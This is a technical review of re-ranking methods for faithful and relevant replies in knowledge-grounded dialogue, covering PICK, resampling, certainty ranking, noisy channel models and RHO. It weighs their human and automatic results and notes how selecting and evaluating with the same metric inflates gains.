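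Min–max scaling would work badly for PICK when the candidates are nearly alike. If ten beams had KF1 scores between 0.82 and 0.84, the scaling would stretch that trivial range until it counted as much as a large difference in relevance. Z-scores based on many conversations would keep the range small.

Even on a common scale, adding the scores lets a high score on one quality make up for a very low score on the other. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) raises this objection to adding rewards during training. A sum can also pass over a balanced reply on the frontier. Suppose three candidates have faithfulness and relevance scores of (1.0, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 1.0). No candidate dominates another. With any weights that add up to 1, the balanced reply totals 0.5, and at least one of the others totals 0.55 or more.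 Comparing candidates by the lower of their two scores would select the balanced reply.

### The human study

For the human study, Wilie and colleagues took 100 random samples from conversations on unfamiliar topics. Six crowdworkers, three of them experienced, rated the replies for faithfulness and relevance on a scale of 1 to 4. All the systems used beam search with 10 beams. The last column shows each system's average KF1 over the full set of unfamiliar topics.

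| Replies | Faithfulness | Relevance | KF1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, most probable beam | 2.26 | 1.48 | 64.5 |
| GPT-2 with PICK | 2.49 | 1.86 | 78.2 |
| T5, most probable beam | 2.51 | 1.87 | 82.7 |
| T5 with PICK | 2.56 | 2.01 | 84.8 |
| Gold replies | 2.64 | 2.09 | – |

With GPT-2, PICK raised ratings of faithfulness by 0.23 and relevance by 0.38, both statistically significant gains. With T5, relevance rose by a significant 0.14, but the 0.05 gain in faithfulness was not significant. Wilie and colleagues conclude that re-ranking improved faithfulness without a trade-off in relevance. The ratings support this conclusion for GPT-2, but for T5 they don't establish that faithfulness improved.

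These are averages, so some replies may have become less relevant while others improved. The ratings are also low. A 2 for relevance means that a reply is "somewhat relevant" but may lack important details or address the context only partly. In the instructions to raters, the example of a 2 is a reply to a person who wants to tour Elvis Presley's home and asks the assistant for its favourite song. The reply gives Presley's birthplace and his move to Memphis at 13, but ignores the question. The replies chosen by PICK and the gold replies both averaged about 2.

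### What counts as faithful in the study

The same Presley reply shows a problem with the faithfulness scale. According to the snippet, Presley was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and moved to Memphis with his family when he was 13. The snippet supports everything in the reply, which leaves out only "with his family". Yet the instructions put the reply in the second-best category, for replies that are partly supported or convey only part of the information. The best category is for replies that are mostly supported and also convey most of the snippet.

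*FaithDial*'s definition of faithfulness has no such requirement, since a reply may use any part of the snippet. On Wilie and colleagues' scale, a short, fully supported answer can score lower than one that recites the snippet. KF1 also favors recitation. The Presley reply has a KF1 of 0.81, close to the average for the replies PICK chose. Some of GPT-2's gain in faithfulness may therefore come from conveying more of the snippet rather than inventing less, and the ratings can't distinguish between the two.

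The relevance scale may also favour fuller replies. Replies lose marks for lacking important details, and only those that address the context "thoroughly" reach the top category. Among the four systems in the table, both ratings rise with KF1, as we would expect if raters rewarded replies for including more of the snippet. But four systems are very few, and the gold replies are evidence against this explanation. They received the highest ratings on both scales, although wizards typically borrow much less from the snippet than these models do. Relevance may also have increased simply because GPT-2's most probable replies sometimes repeat the person's words or make little sense, so almost any sensible statement about the topic would be an improvement.

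Raters also said how much they liked each reply. Those answers would help show whether people welcomed the extra information, but Wilie and colleagues report only faithfulness and relevance.

### Automatic results

The automatic results cover more ways of generating candidates. Each pair of figures in the table below shows the result for ordinary decoding, then for PICK, on familiar topics. PICK re-ranked 5 candidates in the rows for 5 beams and 10 in the other rows.

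| Model and decoding | KF1 (%) | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, top-k sampling | 39.7 → 67.6 | 8.7 → 14.9 |
| GPT-2, nucleus sampling | 46.2 → 72.7 | 11.5 → 16.0 |
| GPT-2, 5 beams | 64.5 → 73.7 | 15.0 → 16.6 |
| GPT-2, 10 beams | 68.9 → 80.4 | 15.4 → 16.7 |
| T5, top-k sampling | 49.3 → 71.8 | 11.7 → 15.9 |
| T5, nucleus sampling | 55.3 → 74.6 | 13.9 → 16.9 |
| T5, 5 beams | 77.8 → 79.6 | 16.3 → 16.3 |
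| T5, 10 beams | 81.8 → 84.3 | 16.2 → 16.1 |

PICK changes the scores most when the candidates are sampled, because ten random draws vary a great deal and a single draw is often poor. With T5 and beam search, KF1 rises by only about 2 points and BLEU-4 barely changes. T5's most probable beam already stays very close to the snippet, and the other beams are probably similar. This is also consistent with the small gain in T5's faithfulness ratings.

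T5's highest BLEU-4, 16.9, came from nucleus sampling with PICK. These replies matched the human replies slightly better than those from T5's ordinary beam search, and overlapped less with the snippet (a KF1 of 74.6 against 81.8). Sampling therefore looks like a promising source of candidates for a re-ranker, but the human study tested only beam search.

In tests with GPT-2, generating more than around ten candidates brought little further increase in overlap with the gold reply, for both beam search and nucleus sampling. Raising the sampling threshold above 3 tokens for top-k or 0.5 for nucleus sampling made the chosen replies worse.

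Wilie and colleagues also tried PICK with KnowledGPT, which finds its own snippet. With nucleus sampling on familiar topics, PICK raised KF1 from 56.0 to 68.9 percent and BLEU-4 from 5.6 to 5.8. Greedy decoding without re-ranking had a KF1 of 56.4 percent and the same BLEU-4 of 5.8. With beam search, which works unusually badly in KnowledGPT, PICK raised KF1 by only 0.6 points, to 47.9 percent.

KF1 here measures overlap with the snippet that KnowledGPT retrieved, which may not be the one the wizard used. Compared with greedy decoding, PICK made the replies follow the retrieved text much more closely but hardly changed their overlap with the human replies. If the retrieved snippet does not suit the conversation, following it more closely could make a reply less relevant. Wilie and colleagues did not collect human ratings for this setting, so the claim about relevance relies on experiments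 that gave the model the snippet the wizard used.

### Re-ranking with one score at a time

Wilie and colleagues re-ranked GPT-2's beams by FED alone, by KF1 alone and by their sum to see what each score contributes. The table gives the results for familiar topics, with 10 beams and 10 candidates.

| How the system chose the reply | BLEU-4 | F1 with gold reply (%) | KF1 (%) | Direct copies of the snippet |
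|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 15.4 | 35.8 | 68.9 | 24.3% |
| FED only | 10.9 | 33.7 | 54.7 | 0.8% |
| KF1 only | 16.9 | 37.4 | 81.1 | 36.1% |
| FED and KF1 | 16.7 | 37.4 | 80.4 | 15.5% |

Re-ranking by each of the two scores selects very different replies from the same search. Using FED alone gives an average KF1 of 54.7 percent, well below that of ordinary beam search, and almost no direct copies. Using the other score raises average KF1 to 81.1 percent, but more than a third of the replies are direct copies. The candidates therefore present a trade-off, at least as these metrics measure it, and designers of a system that uses both scores have to decide how much weight to give each.

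KF1 seems to have most of the weight in PICK's sum. Adding FED to KF1 lowered average KF1 by only 0.7 points, compared with a gap of 26.4 points between the two single-score rules. It still cut direct copies from 36.1 to 15.5 percent. Wilie and colleagues see this as a sign that using both scores helps PICK find replies that are faithful but abstractive.

A short calculation suggests something more modest. The KF1-only rule always picks the candidate with the highest KF1, so adding FED can never raise a reply's KF1. At least 20.6 percent of replies stopped being direct copies. Even if these replies account for the entire 0.7-point loss, their KF1 fell by an average of only 0.7 / 0.206, or 3.4 points. Replacing a single word in a copy of a 20-word snippet lowers KF1 by 5 points. Most of the new replies must therefore be near-copies, perhaps with a pronoun in place of a name or a word or two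 missing.

The comparison with ordinary beam search is similar. PICK reduced direct copies from 24.3 to 15.5 percent, but the other replies moved closer to the snippet, with their average KF1 rising from about 59 to 77 if direct copies are again scored as 100. Near-copies may still sound a little more natural than exact ones, but the drop in direct copies is not evidence that GPT-2 has started to paraphrase the snippet.

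PICK had less effect on direct copying on unfamiliar topics, which is where the human study's samples came from. The share of copies fell from 15.3 percent with ordinary beam search to 13.7 percent with PICK, while KF1 rose from 64.5 to 78.2.

### Choosing and evaluating with the same score

PICK chooses replies partly by KF1, so its high KF1 scores are not independent evidence of faithfulness. Picking the candidate with the highest KF1 from any pool can't lower average KF1, even if KF1 has nothing to do with faithfulness.

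Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference and study it in machine translation. For each English sentence, they generated 20 Chinese translations and used a metric to choose the one most similar to the rest. When they used COMET, a trained model that scores translations, the average COMET score rose from 87.22 with greedy decoding to 88.38. But the score on BLEURT, another trained metric, fell slightly, from 72.89 to 72.55, and BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21. When they used BLEURT to choose, the BLEURT score rose and the COMET score fell.

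Earlier human evaluations favoured this kind of selection over greedy decoding, so some of the improvement may be real. But we can't judge its size from a gain in the same metric used to select the replies. Pombal and colleagues found similar distortions when they compared COMET with human scores. They also warn that evaluating with a different metric may not help if the two metrics have similar biases.

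This warning applies to PICK's BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and F1 results, since borrowing words from the snippet can also raise overlap with the gold reply. In the tests that re-ranked replies by one score at a time, KF1 produced the highest BLEU-4 and the most direct copies.

A stricter test of PICK would judge faithfulness with a measure less dependent on word overlap, such as FaithCritic, and relevance with something other than FED. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used an equivalent design, choosing translations with one fixed metric and evaluating them with five others. It also had people rate the translations from English into Japanese.

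Chawla and colleagues, working with Wizard of Wikipedia, had T5 write a short plan before each reply, listing features such as how closely the reply should follow the snippet or which words it should contain. In some versions, a second model edited the plan after training on examples with high and low combined scores for faithfulness and relevance. The versions that used these scores in training did better on automatic evaluation but worse with human raters than the versions that did not. They think the likely cause is overfitting to the metrics. PICK avoided this outcome in the one setting its human study covered, where it improved human ratings. Those ratings are much better evidence for PICK than its larger gains in KF1.

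### What "no trade-off" means here

PICK can improve both qualities because beam search ranks replies by probability rather than by faithfulness or relevance. The most probable reply may therefore lie inside the frontier, as GPT-2's echo of the remark about tantrums does. The human study shows that such replies are common enough for re-ranking to raise both averages. It doesn't show that a system can keep raising faithfulness without reducing relevance once it has found the better candidates.

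Testing that would require ratings of replies chosen with different weights. Raters saw only the most probable beams and the replies that PICK chose with its fixed sum. They did not see the replies chosen by FED alone, which might have been more relevant than PICK's, or by KF1 alone, which might have been rated more faithful and less relevant. With ratings for several weights, we could draw a curve for human judgements and see where increasing faithfulness starts to reduce relevance.

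The study also does not compare PICK's faithfulness and relevance with those of a model already tuned for faithfulness. Rashkin and colleagues found that T5's replies became less relevant when they added control codes. Wilie and colleagues report only BLEU-4 for systems with these codes, 8.9 for GPT-2 and 8.4 for T5. Their own GPT-2 reached 12.4 with greedy decoding and no re-ranking, so its lead over those systems did not depend on PICK. A higher BLEU-4 also does not show that a reply is more faithful or more relevant.

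The two studies also started from different levels of relevance. Rashkin and colleagues' plain T5 was already near the top of its relevance scale, while Wilie and colleagues' GPT-2 with ordinary beam search averaged only 1.48 out of 4. The scales are too different to compare directly, but PICK clearly had more room to improve relevance, so its success is compatible with the loss that Rashkin and colleagues measured.

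Ladhak and colleagues used a better method for summarisation, comparing systems with controls that copied just as much. A similar test for dialogue would compare PICK's relevance with that of an equally faithful control. The nearest available comparison is between GPT-2 with PICK and T5 with ordinary beam search. Raters gave them almost identical scores, 2.49 and 2.51 for faithfulness and 1.86 and 1.87 for relevance. The models differ, so this is not a proper control, but it suggests that re-ranking helped GPT-2 about as much as replacing it with T5 would have.

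## Other ways of choosing among candidates

PICK scores each candidate by its word overlap with the snippet and by how people are likely to react to it. Other researchers have filtered out replies that fail particular tests, ranked them by how certain the model is, or checked how well another model can recover the knowledge from them. All of these methods improved at least one measure of faithfulness, but only the filtering method, resampling, has human ratings of relevance.

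| Method | Reply it selects | Evidence on relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The first to pass tests of word overlap, objectivity and entailment | Human ratings |
| Certainty-based ranking | The most probable, or the one that agrees most with the other candidates | None in the main results |
| Noisy channel model | One that suits the conversation and makes the snippet easy to predict | Automatic scores |
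| RHO | One that makes the supplied facts in a knowledge graph easy to predict | Human ratings of fluency only |

### Resampling

In resampling, Rashkin and colleagues sample up to ten replies and return the first that passes three tests (high lexical precision, no first person and entailment). They tried this with T5, both with and without control codes. The table shows human ratings out of 5 and the share of replies that the classifier accepted on familiar topics.

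| System | Relevance | Faithfulness | Accepted by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 4.84 | 3.66 | 45.1% |
| T5 with resampling | 4.77 | 4.14 | 74.7% |
| T5 with control codes | 4.66 | 4.64 | 89.0% |
| T5 with both | 4.82 | 4.42 | 94.0% |

Combining control codes with resampling gave better ratings for relevance and faithfulness than resampling alone. Compared with plain T5, the combination raised faithfulness by 0.76 points and lowered relevance by only 0.02, so it came close to avoiding the trade-off. Replies with control codes alone were even more faithful, but less relevant. With 100 replies per system, the differences between the ratings of 4.77, 4.82 and 4.84 may be due to chance.

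Resampling may do little harm to relevance because it doesn't look for an extreme score. Let A be the set of replies that pass the tests. If the system keeps drawing until it finds one, it returns a reply y from A with probability

p(y | x, k) / Σ p(y′ | x, k), summed over all y′ in A

Resampling returns passing replies in proportion to their probability under the original model, so the model's tendency to favor replies that fit the conversation still affects which one is returned. A rule that picks the highest KF1 will instead choose a near-copy whenever one is available. But none of the three tests uses the dialogue history, so relevance can still fall under resampling if most of the passing replies are recitations.

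Resampling also needs a model that writes acceptable replies fairly often. If each draw passes with probability q, the chance of at least one success in ten draws is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰. This is 97 percent when q is 0.3, 40 percent when q is 0.05 and 10 percent when q is 0.01. With plain T5, the classifier rejected 25.3 percent of the returned replies, so resampling must have failed in at least that share of conversations. With control codes, the minimum falls to 6.0 percent. Rashkin and colleagues also found that the limit on the number of draws mattered more without the codes.

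In one of their examples, a person asks whether the other speaker has ever snowboarded. According to the snippet, the sport's popularity in the United States peaked in 2007 and has declined since. With resampling alone, GPT-2's reply began "i have never been, but i've been to the united states". This uses the first person, so all ten draws must have failed. With control codes added, the reply was "yes, it has been in a decline since 2007". The decline since 2007 comes from the snippet, but the "yes" implies that the speaker has snowboarded, and a search for first-person pronouns can't detect that.

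Resampling did better on the question of whether George Foreman invented his grill. Plain GPT-2 and GPT-2 with control codes both wrongly said that he did. With resampling alone, GPT-2 answered "no, but the concept for the grill was created by michael boehm". The same model could therefore produce the right answer, although another set of random samples might not have included it.

### Ranking by certainty

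A model that is making something up often has many plausible ways to continue, so its replies should be less probable and vary more from one sample to the next. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, use this idea to rank candidates in two ways. One is the average log-probability of the reply's tokens:

C(y) = (1 / |y|) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, k)

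The other is an agreement score. For candidates y₁ to y_N, it adds up an entailment classifier's estimates that candidate yᵢ and each candidate yⱼ entail each other:

A(yᵢ) = Σⱼ p(yᵢ and yⱼ entail each other)

Suppose three of five candidates give Thierry Henry's birth year as 1977, one gives 1987 and one is a question about football. The agreement score will be highest for one of the three that give 1977. However, the score doesn't compare candidates with the snippet, so if three had given 1987, it would have been highest for one with the wrong year.

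Wan and colleagues trained four models, with between 117 million and 3 billion parameters, on *FaithDial*. The system chose each reply from five candidates, and they used FaithCritic to classify the chosen replies as faithful or not. The table shows the percentage classed as faithful for the smallest model, a version of GPT-2.

| Decoding | Selection | *FaithDial* | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
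| Nucleus sampling | None | 91.2 | 38.3 | 14.6 |
| Nucleus sampling | Average log-probability | 97.6 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Nucleus sampling | Agreement | 95.7 | 40.8 | 15.1 |
| Beam search | None | 66.0 | 43.2 | 12.1 |
| Beam search | Average log-probability | 73.9 | 42.9 | 11.6 |
| Beam search | Agreement | 71.6 | 44.8 | 13.2 |

Both scores helped with nucleus sampling on all three datasets. With beam search, the gains were large only on FaithDial, and average log-probability slightly reduced faithfulness on the other two. For OpenLlama, the largest model, both scores made beam search worse on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Its share of faithful replies on CMU-DoG fell from 44.1 to 41.9 percent with average log-probability and to 40.6 percent with agreement. Beam search already favours probable replies, so ranking its output by average probability mainly changes how much length matters.

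For T5, ordinary beam search without re-ranking did better than ranking nucleus samples by average log-probability. Beam search reached 99.3 percent on *FaithDial* and 66.1 percent on CMU-DoG, compared with 95.3 and 54.8 percent for the ranked samples. Ranking samples this way is a rough search for a highly probable reply, which beam search does more directly.

It may therefore also lead to copying. In the earlier example of a 20-word copy and a ten-word reply in the model's own words, the geometric average probability per word is 0.85 for the copy and 0.48 for the other reply, so average log-probability ranks the copy higher. A single sample produces the full copy about 4 percent of the time, but the chance of getting at least one copy rises to about 17 percent with five samples and 54 percent with twenty. Wan and colleagues' main results don't include a measure of copying, so it is unclear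 how often this happened.

In tests with the smallest model on *FaithDial*, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 20 helped selection by agreement score more than by average log-probability. With beam search, the share of faithful replies rose from 71.6 to 78.1 percent for the agreement score and fell from 73.9 to 72.9 percent for average log-probability. A larger group of candidates makes it clearer which content the model repeats.

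Certainty only weakly predicts whether an individual reply is faithful. Across the four models, hallucination's correlation with average log-probability ranged from −0.17 to −0.27, and its correlation with agreement ranged from −0.07 to −0.17. Bland replies use predictable words and are likely to agree with one another, so these scores could also improve faithfulness by favouring replies that say very little. The main results report only faithfulness, without the relevance ratings that would show whether this happened.

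### The noisy channel model

A system can also judge a reply by working backwards from it to the snippet. Speech recognition long used this approach, choosing the sentence that was plausible in itself and best accounted for the recorded sound. Daheim, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Factuality in Document-Grounded Dialog Systems Using a Noisy Channel Model*, apply it to dialogue. By Bayes' theorem,

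p(y | x, k) = p(k | x, y) × p(y | x) / p(k | x)

The denominator is the same for every reply to the same conversation and snippet, so it doesn't affect the ranking:

p(y | x, k) ∝ p(k | x, y) × p(y | x)

The first factor is the channel model, which predicts the snippet word by word from the conversation and the reply. The second is an ordinary dialogue model that never receives the snippet. The channel model provides another way to estimate the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between reply and snippet, because

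PMI(y; k | x) = log p(k | x, y) − log p(k | x)

With perfect probabilities, this would rank replies exactly as the original model does. In practice, the models make different mistakes, and the researchers can give the factors different weights:

score(y) = λ₁ × log p(k | x, y) + λ₂ × log p(y | x)

For re-ranking, they set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 0.2, so the faithfulness term had 2.5 times the weight of the relevance term. They also describe adding the original model's log-probability to the score. If that log-probability has a weight of 1, the ratio falls to 1.25.

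The channel model penalises generic replies because they contain no clues to the snippet. Suppose the channel model gives each word of the 25-word snippet about Henry a probability of 0.8 if the reply contains that word and 0.1 if it doesn't.

| Reply | Snippet words in the reply | log₁₀ p(k \| x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know much about him" | 0 | −25.0 |
| "He was born on August 17, 1977" | 4 | −21.4 |
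| Near-copy about his career | 20 | −6.9 |

The generic reply rightly gets the lowest score, but the near-copy scores far higher than the reply with the date of birth, even though the person asked how old Henry is. The channel model gives higher scores to replies that convey more of the snippet, whether or not the person needs the information. It also doesn't directly test faithfulness, which requires the snippet to support everything in the reply. Adding an invented remark to a good reply may leave the snippet just as easy to predict.

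In customer service, conveying more of the source is often useful. In *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10*, Thulke, Daheim and colleagues (2023) suggest that the channel model could prevent a system from leaving out important details. In one example from Daheim and colleagues, the original model did not mention that a customer must show an ID card to collect a train ticket, but the noisy channel model did.

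### Re-ranking and online decoding

The simplest way to use the noisy channel model is to generate complete replies by beam search and re-rank them. Daheim and colleagues also developed online decoding, which uses the channel model during the search to keep promising partial replies that ordinary beam search might drop. They trained the channel model on shortened replies so it could score unfinished ones.

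Scoring every possible next token this way would take too long. With 10 partial replies and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each step would need 500,000 evaluations. The method therefore uses the original model to choose the next tokens and applies the noisy channel score only to the partial replies. Decoding can still take up to ten times as long as with the original model.

An earlier algorithm, from *Pretraining the Noisy Channel Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2021), extends each partial reply with several likely tokens and then applies the noisy channel score to all the results. Daheim and colleagues found that their version gave better Q² scores for the same computation. On Wizard of Wikipedia, even ordinary beam search did better than the earlier algorithm with the same amount of computation.

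They tested both methods with BART, a pre-trained language model, on several kinds of conversation. In Personachat, the snippet is a short description of the speaker's invented personality. DSTC9 consists of customer-service conversations, and Doc2Dial covers questions about government services. Each cell gives the results for ordinary beam search, re-ranking and online decoding, in that order.

| Dataset | Q² | KF1 (%) | BLEU |
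|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, familiar topics | 0.86 / 0.89 / 0.89 | 74.5 / 75.3 / 79.8 | 18.3 / 18.5 / 18.0 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, unfamiliar topics | 0.87 / 0.90 / 0.89 | 74.3 / 78.5 / 79.6 | 18.7 / 18.8 / 18.0 |
| *FaithDial* | 0.86 / 0.89 / 0.89 | 69.9 / 74.4 / 77.6 | 15.2 / 14.4 / 13.7 |
| Personachat | 0.35 / 0.48 / 0.47 | 14.0 / 22.9 / 25.6 | 5.6 / 5.5 / 5.6 |
| DSTC9 | 0.71 / 0.76 / 0.75 | 61.9 / 68.4 / 68.8 | 18.6 / 18.3 / 17.7 |
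| Doc2Dial | 0.78 / 0.83 / 0.80 | 80.4 / 84.3 / 83.3 | 50.1 / 49.9 / 49.3 |

Re-ranking raised Q² on every dataset. Online decoding never scored higher than re-ranking on Q², although it had a higher KF1 on every dataset except Doc2Dial. Compared with re-ranking, it therefore tended to bring replies closer to the snippet's wording without making them more faithful by Q². The researchers chose the weights λ by Q² on separate validation data, which may make the gains look larger than they would on another measure.

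The noisy channel model also improved replies when the system had to find the document itself. On DSTC9, a search model chose the right document 87.2 percent of the time, and online decoding raised Q² from 0.66 to 0.69.

### Does the noisy channel model preserve relevance?

Daheim and colleagues relied on automatic metrics and their own reading of sample replies, and reported no human ratings. Their nearest measure of relevance is perplexity under a dialogue model without access to the snippet. Low perplexity means the reply is a predictable next turn. When they raised λ₁ from 0 to 1 on Personachat with online decoding, keeping λ₂ at 0.5, Q² rose from 0.34 to 0.43. But perplexity also rose, from 9.1 to 11.9, and the share of the reply that followed the snippet's wording in order rose from 33 to 38 percent.

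One setting, with λ₁ at 1 and λ₂ at 5, seems to avoid the trade-off. Compared with ordinary decoding, it raised Q² from 0.36 to 0.38 and lowered perplexity from 9.6 to 8.7, with the same amount of copying. But BLEU fell from 5.6 to 3.9, and perplexity favours bland replies. The human replies had a perplexity of 18.3 and a Q² of 0.26, so they would rank below the output of all these settings on both scores.

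The researchers chose sample replies that illustrate both successes and failures. In one Personachat conversation, a person says that marriage is fun and that they have just bought their first house. According to the snippet, the other speaker comes from a small town. The original model's reply includes a question about where the person is from and a claim to come from a small town in the Midwest, but the snippet doesn't mention the Midwest. The re-ranked reply leaves out the Midwest, which makes it more faithful, and begins with "that's great!", which makes it more relevant.

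In another conversation, a person says that their German shepherd is called Barnaby. The snippet describes someone who plays softball, works in insurance and lost their mother when young. The original model generates a question about whether the person has any pets, and re-ranking replaces it with a question about their job. Online decoding produces "that's a cute name", which suits the conversation but uses nothing from the snippet. With control codes, the model produces "my mom passed away when i was young", which the snippet fully supports but no one would expect at that point. The snippet is a poor match for the remark, and none of the methods produces a reply that uses it well.

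A model that never receives the snippet can learn from ordinary conversations without snippets, so extra training data might be an easy way to improve relevance. Daheim and colleagues tried this, and the results varied by dataset. On *FaithDial*, re-ranking with the additional data raised BLEU from 14.4 to 15.3 but lowered Q² from 0.89 to 0.87.

In their later paper on Elastic Weight Removal, Daheim and colleagues tested noisy channel re-ranking again with Flan-T5 and found smaller gains. On familiar Wizard of Wikipedia topics, re-ranking lowered the share of replies that FaithCritic flagged as hallucinated only from 24.3 to 24.0 percent, while density, the measure of long copied passages, rose from 12.4 to 13.1. With a model three times the size, the flagged share fell from 26.7 to 22.3 percent, but Q² also fell slightly. Having fewer candidates may explain some of the difference from the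 earlier results, since the later tests used 10 beams and the earlier ones allowed up to 30. The later paper's human study did not include this method.

At DSTC10, a 2021 competition based on spoken customer-service conversations, human judges assessed a complete system that included a noisy channel model. Thulke, Daheim and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Document-Grounded Dialog Systems to Spoken Conversations using Data Augmentation*, report that the noisy channel model reduced the number of short and generic replies. Their best system came first in the automatic evaluation and third in the human one. These rankings also depend on how well each system recognised questions and found documents, so they don't isolate the effect of the noisy channel model.

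Results from the same competition suggest that faithfulness and relevance conflict less in customer service. Thulke and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 among the finalists between word overlap with the document and human ratings of appropriateness, compared with 0.33 in the previous year's competition. A customer who asks about a hotel's rules wants the information in the document, so repeating more of it often answers the question. But a system that finds the right document more often can also score higher on both measures, even if its replies are no better written.

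### RHO and the knowledge graph

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RHO (ρ)*, replace the text snippet with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as "X-Men 2, directed by, Bryan Singer". RHO is a version of BART with two additions that combine information from the graph with the words of the conversation. It generates four candidates by beam search, then re-ranks them with a separate model.

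The re-ranker estimates the probability of walking through the supplied part of the graph, G, given the conversation and a candidate reply. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the steps of the walk, the system chooses

ŷ = argmax over y in C of p(G | x, y)

p(G | x, y) = Πₜ p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, x, y)

where C is the set of candidates. This is the channel half of a noisy channel model, applied to a graph. It has no separate term for how probable the reply is in the conversation, so relevance depends mainly on the quality of the four candidates.

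The re-ranker contributes little compared with the rest of the system. The table compares RHO with BART plus Neural Path Hunter, an earlier method that replaces doubtful names in a finished reply with names from the graph. FeQA measures faithfulness by comparing answers drawn from the source and the reply.

| System | Faithful according to people | FeQA | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART with Neural Path Hunter | 75.0% | 42.4 | 15.5 |
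| RHO without re-ranking | 80.7% | 46.0 | 20.6 |
| RHO with re-ranking | 81.7% | 48.0 | 19.1 |

Re-ranking accounts for one point of the 6.7-point lead over the earlier method in human ratings of faithfulness. Three raters judged each of 100 replies, so one point is three judgements out of 300, which could easily be chance. The re-ranker had only four candidates to choose from, and it is not very accurate. In a separate test, it ranked the correct path first only 20.5 percent of the time.

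Re-ranking also lowered BLEU-4 by 1.5 points. Ji and colleagues point out that some human replies in the dataset are unfaithful, so a response that follows the graph more closely can match those replies less well. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that re-ranking made responses less relevant.

In their example of successful re-ranking, a person asks, "Do you like Natalie Portman?" The graph contains the facts that she starred in *No Strings Attached* and that the film is a romantic comedy. The most probable reply names the film and asks whether the person has seen it. The re-ranker chooses one that also gives the genre and asks whether the person likes romantic comedies. The graph supports the factual claims in both replies, apart from the "yes" at the start of each. Re-ranking has made the reply more complete, which the formula favours, but no more faithful.

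Raters compared the fluency of replies from RHO and earlier systems, but did not judge whether the replies answered the person. With or without re-ranking, RHO was slightly more fluent than BART with Neural Path Hunter. However, Ji and colleagues found that the full system sometimes gives replies that are irrelevant or connect poorly with the last message. They attribute this to the system's focus on reducing hallucination, but do not report whether re-ranking makes such replies more common.

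## What limits re-ranking

RHO usually had four candidates and PICK had ten, and neither could return a reply that the language model had not generated. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good reply, but the scorer has to rank it first, and each extra candidate is another chance for a bad reply to score well.

### The pool of candidates

The same calculation as for resampling applies to any pool of independent samples. If a share q of a model's samples for a conversation are both faithful and relevant, the chance that n of them include at least one such reply is

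P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each sample independently has probability q of being acceptable, the chance that ten samples include at least one acceptable response is 65 percent when q is 0.1 but only 18 percent when q is 0.02. Reaching 95 percent takes 29 samples in the first case and 149 in the second.

Using the average value of q, the probability that a single sample is a good reply, overestimates how often re-ranking can succeed, because q varies between conversations. Suppose q is 0.2 in half of all conversations and zero in the other half, where the snippet has nothing to do with what the person said. Ten samples then include a good reply 89 percent of the time in the first half and never in the second, which is 45 percent overall. If q were 0.1 in every conversation, the figure would be 65 percent. Taking more samples can't raise the overall figure above 50 percent, because half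 of the conversations never produce a good reply.

Beam candidates usually do worse than the formula suggests because they are not independent. They often share a long opening and differ only in a word or two near the end. If ten beams are variants of just two replies, they offer roughly as many chances as two samples, or 19 percent when q is 0.1. (This is only a rough guide, since beam search doesn't draw replies at random, and the most probable replies may be better or worse than typical samples.)

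PICK's gains in overlap with the gold replies levelled off at about ten candidates, and Wilie and colleagues think this is because the best candidate is usually among the first ten. Widening the beam beyond ten while still re-ranking only ten candidates did not help either.

Another possible explanation is that larger pools contain better replies, but PICK fails to choose them. Wilie and colleagues' examples of errors from a search with 50 beams support this, because in most of them the researchers found a better candidate that PICK had not chosen. F1 with the gold reply would also miss improvements in replies that use different words from the gold reply.

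Even with a perfect scorer, each extra candidate adds less than the one before. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a setting where the true quality of replies follows a normal distribution. The best of n replies is then, on average, at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations better than the mean. The average gain is 1.54 standard deviations for ten replies and 2.51 for a hundred, so the first ten replies add more than the next ninety.

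### Errors in the score

Wilie and colleagues divide PICK's errors into three kinds. In some cases, a better candidate is available but does not get the highest score. For example, one speaker says that an album sold 30 million copies, and the other replies, "Really? That's insane! I didn't know that". PICK chose a reply that repeats the sales figure, adds the American sales and calls the album the best-selling debut. Another candidate, "It is the best selling debut album of all time!", responds to the second speaker's surprise with something new.

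PICK's repetitive reply has a KF1 of 0.74, against about 0.3 for the livelier one. KF1 doesn't take the conversation into account, so PICK's reply isn't marked down for repeating what the person has just heard. In the snippet, the album is the best-selling debut in the United States. The livelier reply leaves out the country, so a strict judge of faithfulness might reject it, but PICK's reply leaves it out too.

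Other errors happen because a near-copy of the snippet overlaps with it very heavily. In a conversation about the first game of American football, a person asks, "Do you know who the teams were?" According to the snippet, Rutgers and Princeton played the match on November 6, 1869, under rules based on those of association football. PICK returned the whole snippet, including the date, which the person already knew, instead of the candidate "The teams were Rutgers and Princeton."

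Without articles and punctuation, the snippet has 27 words. The short answer has five, four of them from the snippet, so its KF1 is 8/32, or 0.25. The copy's KF1 is 1, so PICK would choose the short answer only if that answer's FED score were more than 0.75 higher than the copy's. A rater might call both replies relevant because both contain the answer, but only the short one sounds like a reply to the question.

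The remaining errors arise when the snippet doesn't suit the conversation. In one example, a person asks what happens in bowling if you don't hit any pins, but the snippet gives only the maximum score, which is 300 for 12 strikes in a row. PICK chose a response that repeated this almost word for word. The alternative that Wilie and colleagues list is "If you don't hit any pins, you get 12 strikes in a row", which addresses the question but makes no sense. PICK arguably made the better choice, and a better scorer would not have helped much unless the pool also contained a response like "I don't know".

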